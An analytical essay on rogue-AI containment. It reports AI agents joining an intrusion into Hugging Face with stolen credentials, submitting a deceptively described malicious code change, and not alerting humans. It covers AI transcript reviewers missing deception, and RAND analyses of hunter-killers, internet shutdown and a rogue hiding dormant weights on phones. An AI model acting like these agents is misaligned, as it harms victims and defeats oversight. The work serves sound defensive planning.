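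Other agents behaved better. Some read the board, judged the break-in unethical and left. One had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose to do neither, although it continued with the intrusion. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, through an account the agents had no right to use. An agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so it had real scruples but applied them selectively.

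OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. That would be the closest any of them came to defending the victim. But in the message OpenAI quotes as an example, the agent only declines to join the attack, so the claim needs better evidence.

An AI that refuses to join an attack doesn't necessarily warn anybody about it. Containment depends on warnings, and METR found no agent that alerted a human. But nobody had appointed these agents as guards or given them an obvious way to report. One considered notifying someone and concluded, "No user." A monitor with clear instructions and a direct way to contact the security team might do much better. Still, the incident shows that a capable AI won't necessarily become a defender when it sees others doing wrong, which is a problem for any plan that relies on well-behaved AIs to step in.

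### When AIs investigate AIs

METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The result was well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR's staff could check only parts of it. One assistant missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets.

In a subtler failure, an assistant summarised an episode in which an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second assistant review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the message board had approved the change. The second assistant was treating the board's approval as valid permission, as the attackers had.

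METR acknowledged that its method could fail if the assistants lied. Critics went further, arguing that if the models had really been scheming together, having one of them read the evidence would have failed completely. The critics are right to warn about future cases, but their argument is a less persuasive reason to dismiss the findings, because the assistants reported a great deal of damaging evidence about their own model and the one that led the attack.

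Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did most of the transcript analysis and half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. He concluded that there are no good ways to understand or oversee what AI "swarms" are doing.

People couldn't realistically read all the transcripts themselves instead. A transcript of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, and many of these were several times longer. People can read a random sample, but if 1% of transcripts contained serious deception, a sample of 30 would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 300.

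Investigators could do better by using models from several developers and comparing their answers. They could also mix invented transcripts containing known deceptions in with the real ones and count how many of those deceptions the models report. If a model finds 19 out of 20, investigators have reason to trust it somewhat, provided it can't distinguish the invented transcripts from the real ones.

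### The danger posed by the defender

A defensive AI becomes both more useful and more dangerous as people give it more independence. A monitor that can only read logs can still do harm by not reporting a rogue. If it can also cancel passwords and disconnect machines, it can stop a rogue within seconds, but it can use the same powers to lock the staff out. The danger is greatest with an AI that hunts rogues, because it must be able to break into other people's computers.

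Some features that make a defensive AI effective also make it hard to correct. A rogue AI would try to switch off the AIs guarding against it, so designers want guards that are difficult to switch off. They also want a guard's methods to be secret, because a rogue AI could avoid methods it knew about. If the guard itself went wrong, its operators would have to correct a system that was built to survive sabotage and that few of them understood.

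A defensive AI could cause a disaster without turning against anyone. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update could do so much damage because security software needs deep access to the machines it protects. An attacker might also use false evidence to trick a defensive AI into shutting down a healthy hospital network to stop a rogue AI that wasn't there.

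A rough calculation shows how safe a defensive AI must be before it is worth letting it act alone. Suppose an organisation faces two serious attacks a year, each costing $10 million if it succeeds. A defender that waits for human approval stops 60% of them, and one that acts alone stops 95%. Acting alone then saves 0.35 × 2 × $10 million = $7 million a year. If a rogue defender would cause $1 billion of damage, letting it act alone is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of it going rogue is below 0.7%. Nobody can currently measure such a small chance with confidence, because models often suspect they are being tested.

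If attacks cost $100 million each, the acceptable chance rises to 7%. People in an emergency may therefore have good reason to give a defender powers they would normally refuse it. A rogue defender, or someone who had hijacked one, would benefit from faking an emergency.

### Precautions and their costs

Using guards from different developers reduces shared failures and makes it harder for copies of the same model to cooperate. But a company would have to show its most secret work to a competitor's model, and OpenAI wouldn't even let METR publish some details of how the agents' containers reset. The best available outside model may also be weaker than the one it guards. And different developers still train on much of the same data, so their models may be more alike than they appear.

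Narrow powers limit what a disloyal monitor can do. A monitor might be able to pause an agent but not start one, write code or contact other monitors. It could also judge each case with no memory of working alongside the agent, which the peer-preservation results suggest would reduce favouritism. But a monitor that sees one agent at a time may miss a conspiracy among a thousand. Drexler's advice to restrict communication conflicts here with Greenblatt's problem of overseeing swarms, because someone has to combine what the monitors see. A separate system could do that using their reports, but a rogue AI would then have the most reason to deceive that system.

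A defensive AI must also distinguish authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. OpenAI is building exercises that train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Ordinary software could enforce part of this by accepting certain commands only if a named member of staff has cryptographically signed them. But a defensive AI that distrusts other AIs may respond more slowly to their genuine warnings.

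The last precaution is to let defensive AIs take reversible steps alone but require human approval for irreversible ones. Pausing a run, blocking an account or isolating a server does limited harm if the alarm is false, at least inside an AI company. Deleting the only copy of a system, attacking a foreign network or cutting power to a city should need approval, preferably from two people who have seen evidence from different sources. Waiting for approval could give a fast rogue AI time to do more damage. Approval is also a weak check if the AI that proposed the action wrote the summary both people rely on.

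## What could be done once a rogue AI had spread?

When OpenAI ended the test behind the Hugging Face attack, it could stop the agents because their models ran on computers it controlled. A rogue AI whose weights had been copied to other people's machines would keep running after such a shutdown. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly across 50 data centres. Cutting the power to one data centre would remove 20 copies, and if the rest double in number every three days, they would replace those 20 in about two hours. Removing 99% of the copies would set the group back by about 20 days, and removing all but one by about 30. Defenders could use that time to repair the flaws that let the copies spread, but they would still have to find every remaining copy, and some might be stored on a disk without running.

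Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Their developers know which ones, but nobody would have a list of the data centres a rogue AI had spread to.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens an imminent catastrophe, and may be able to survive without people to maintain it. The paper covers only responses that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: releasing another AI, shutting down the internet, and detonating nuclear weapons in space.

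### Digital vermin and hunter-killers

Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI is using and waste its computing power. Vermeer credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, and compares it to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. Criminals already spread software that uses other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, and vermin would work similarly but do useless calculations instead.

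Vermin would have to break into machines that the rogue might have secured against them, and rewrite themselves as it found ways to remove them. Vermeer assumes that people could build software able to break in, since the rogue would already have shown that this was possible. It is less clear that vermin could adapt quickly enough to compete with a powerful AI. They would also harm the machines' owners. If vermin took half the processing time on a hospital server where a rogue was hiding, the hospital's own programs would slow down too.

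Ideally, vermin would contain a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue might find and use it. A program that rewrites itself may also lose its switch. If the switch had broken in one in a million of 100 million copies, 100 copies would ignore it, and their descendants would too.

A hunter-killer AI would look for the rogue on each machine and delete it. It would need to break into computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible, because a hunter that has to respect limits could lose to a rogue that has none. But if people removed the limits, they would be releasing a second AI that breaks into computers, spreads by itself and, like other defensive AIs, is hard to switch off.

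The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. A rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could, while the hunter's operators could give it whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunter, if more computing power makes an AI more capable in practice.

The table uses a simple calculation to show how well a hunter would have to perform. It starts with 10,000 copies and gives the time until the average number remaining falls below one.

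| Share of copies the hunter removes each day | If the rogue doubles every 3 days | If it doubles every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never: the rogue keeps growing | 193 days |
| 20% | Never: the rogue grows slightly | 56 days |
| 30% | 73 days | 31 days |
| 50% | 20 days | 14 days |

A hunter that removes less than about a fifth of the copies each day has no lasting effect on the faster rogue. Slowing the rogue's spread, for instance by repairing software, makes even a mediocre hunter useful. Real results would probably be worse, because the hunter would remove the easiest copies to find first and the remaining ones would be harder to find.

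In August 2003 someone released a well-intentioned worm, much simpler than an AI, to hunt another worm. Welchia broke into Windows computers, deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to delete itself the following year. But its search for more machines produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks.

### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of many separately run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these providers to do this, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad. Automated systems might also detect the change and reverse it.

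Another target is the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers are based in the United States, so shutting it down would be easier to arrange. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even a fairly weak agent could also save a list of numerical addresses and use them directly, so a shutdown would inconvenience people much more than it would the AI.

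The most thorough approach is to disconnect the internet's equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to cut everything in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic connections and companies' private cables would still work.

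All three methods would at best stop the rogue from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

### Nuclear weapons in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could be used to try to destroy the electronics that the rogue AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates damaging voltages in wires on the ground. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away.

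Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer notes that large data centres may be especially well shielded. The attack could therefore wreck the electricity grid, which has long exposed wires, but spare many of the chips. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a war and fire back.

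| Option | Feasibility | Speed | Side effects | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | Speculative | Unknown | Slower or unusable computers, perhaps permanently | Vermin adapt faster than the rogue can remove them |
| Hunter-killer AI | Speculative | Depends on how fast it finds copies | Break-ins to innocent people's machines, and possibly a second rogue | It can beat the rogue and still obey people |
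| Internet shutdown | Partly possible with many countries' help | About a day for name servers, longer for cables | Failures in finance, public safety and emergency coordination | The rogue can't find other routes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Weapons exist, but the effect is unpredictable | Fast, with pauses between explosions | Ruined power grids and a risk of nuclear war | It hurts the rogue more than people, and nobody retaliates |

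Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. The AI options look more promising but are highly speculative. Governments could use AI tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and use the pulse only as a last resort. Planning with other countries in advance would make other responses possible, but preventing such a crisis matters most.

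These conclusions depend heavily on the premise. No AI today can run power stations and chip factories without people, and a rogue would find few suitable machines for copies of the largest models. In the paper, several options fail only because a clever enough AI might get around them. The requirement that America act alone also rules out most measures that would be sensible against a lesser threat. Vermeer acknowledges this, saying that if authorities could identify specific targets, they would do better to cut power to a group of data centres than to set off a pulse.

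### A weaker rogue, or one that has barely spread

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, takes up these other cases in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which sorts rogue AIs by how capable and how entrenched they are.

A weak AI that has hardly spread is a "nuisance rogue", and operators can deal with it by isolating the machines it uses. A very capable AI that has just escaped is much more dangerous, but for a short time it still depends on computers that people can identify. This is the best time to cut off a data centre, even on incomplete evidence, because shutting down one building unnecessarily for a day is far less disruptive than any of the worldwide options.

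The third case is a swarm of modestly capable agents on many cloud servers and household devices. This seems the most likely of the widespread cases in the near future, because small models need less hardware. A hunter also looks most useful in this case. If the swarm runs on a small public model, defenders can use a far more capable one, which would probably still be effective under tight control. The hunter could search network records for signs of the rogue and send the addresses to internet providers, who would disconnect the machines or warn their owners, so it might not have to break into anything. Vermin look worse here, since they would harm many innocent owners to slow a fairly weak opponent.

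In the fourth case, the rogue is both very capable and deeply entrenched, as in Vermeer's paper. Gruetzemacher would then be willing to shut down power and industry, but only to prevent something even worse. As a rule of thumb, governments should take a measure only when the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a rogue AI from eliminating it, and thinks hunters are better suited to elimination because they can't immediately cut off the power and networks that an AI needs. Vermeer's sequence starts with the AI tools. The order matters because a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach much after a shutdown. Defenders could avoid this problem by installing hunters inside each part of the network before separating the parts, which would take preparation.

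A rogue AI that has spread is hard to eliminate because copies of it can lie dormant. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue that splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects reports that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI. A 119-gigabyte model, like the Qwen model in the Palisade experiments, would take up only 119 megabytes on each of 1,000 phones. It would run extremely slowly in that form, but it could look for better hardware. The surest remedy is to replace the equipment or leave it disconnected, but Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

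### A rehearsal at RAND

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants each time. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and had two hours to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

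In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

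The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, for unknown reasons, and that the agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories. All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

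Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Participants also wanted rules of engagement for fighting a nonhuman opponent. Generous and colleagues think traditional defence planning lacks such rules too.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Vermeer helped write the report on it, so the exercise isn't independent support for the paper on technical options. The exercise also made attribution easier than it might be in reality, because the organisers told participants the answer after a week. Copies that doubled every three days would have multiplied fivefold in that week.

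Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was attacking. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### Finding the machines and the money

Isolating infected machines requires knowing where they are. The participants in RAND's exercise didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest ones. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted arrangements with the companies that make and run such systems, including foreign companies. Some participants suggested physical shutdown switches that a hacker couldn't override. Governments could also keep track of where advanced chips are, which would give investigators fewer places to search.

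Courts can make some clean-up work legal. In January 2024 the US government announced that the FBI had used a court order to delete malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked. That is close to what an AI would do if it hunted down a rogue AI under human supervision, but an American court can't authorise a clean-up in another country.

Investigators could also trace a rogue AI's payments if it rents its computers, but not if it steals them. For example, if ten bank accounts each paid for 20 cloud accounts, investigators who found one cloud account could trace it to the bank account that paid for it, and from there to the other 19 cloud accounts. Banks and cloud companies would need a lawful way to share this information within hours.

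Participants in the exercise also wanted a team that could quickly investigate an unfamiliar AI, but noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies, so governments would need to arrange contracts and security clearances beforehand. The team would need a way to communicate that didn't depend on networks the rogue AI might control. It could practise by removing a harmless AI worm from an isolated network, with some copies hidden and dormant, and counting how many copies it missed.

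Backups for food, water, medicine and electricity would help in a crisis, whatever its cause. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience to be central to national AI strategy.

Rival states would need to talk early, since copies of the AI could cross a border within minutes. They could use a channel agreed in advance to share evidence that each side can check for itself, such as a sample of the AI's software and the addresses it uses. Chatham House suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a UN office could draw up procedures for AI incidents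 that cross borders.

### What governments had in place by late 2026

Some governments had begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The list concerns monitoring and prevention, so it shows that officials take the danger seriously but not that they could remove a rogue AI.

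Britain had also recognised the risk. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the science department's register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* describes a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for emergency legal powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models. The month after the Hugging Face attack, GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* complained that no regulatory framework was in prospect.

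Exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France revealed more basic gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI attacks, and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. The attackers in this scenario were criminals, but these gaps would cause at least as much trouble with a rogue AI. In the second turn, a similar model appeared that anyone could download, and the officials lost the influence they had through the original model's developer.

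The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on an expert meeting in Athens and drawing on 36 experts from 12 countries, also called preparedness for severe AI risks inadequate. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", although the phrase has appeared in a US Senate bill. Reporting rules may also be too slow. California ordinarily allows 15 days to report a critical incident, and in that time copies that doubled every three days would multiply 32-fold.

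In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the United States were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. But according to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, which would do little to help anyone find and remove a rogue AI.

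A proposal in Congress to require a kill switch on advanced AI had support from both parties and some of the industry. Curi reports that experts doubted whether turning off all AI systems was viable. A switch at OpenAI could have stopped the July agents sooner if somebody had used it, but it wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on a hijacked server abroad. The authorities would have to find the server and persuade its owner, or another government, to turn it off.
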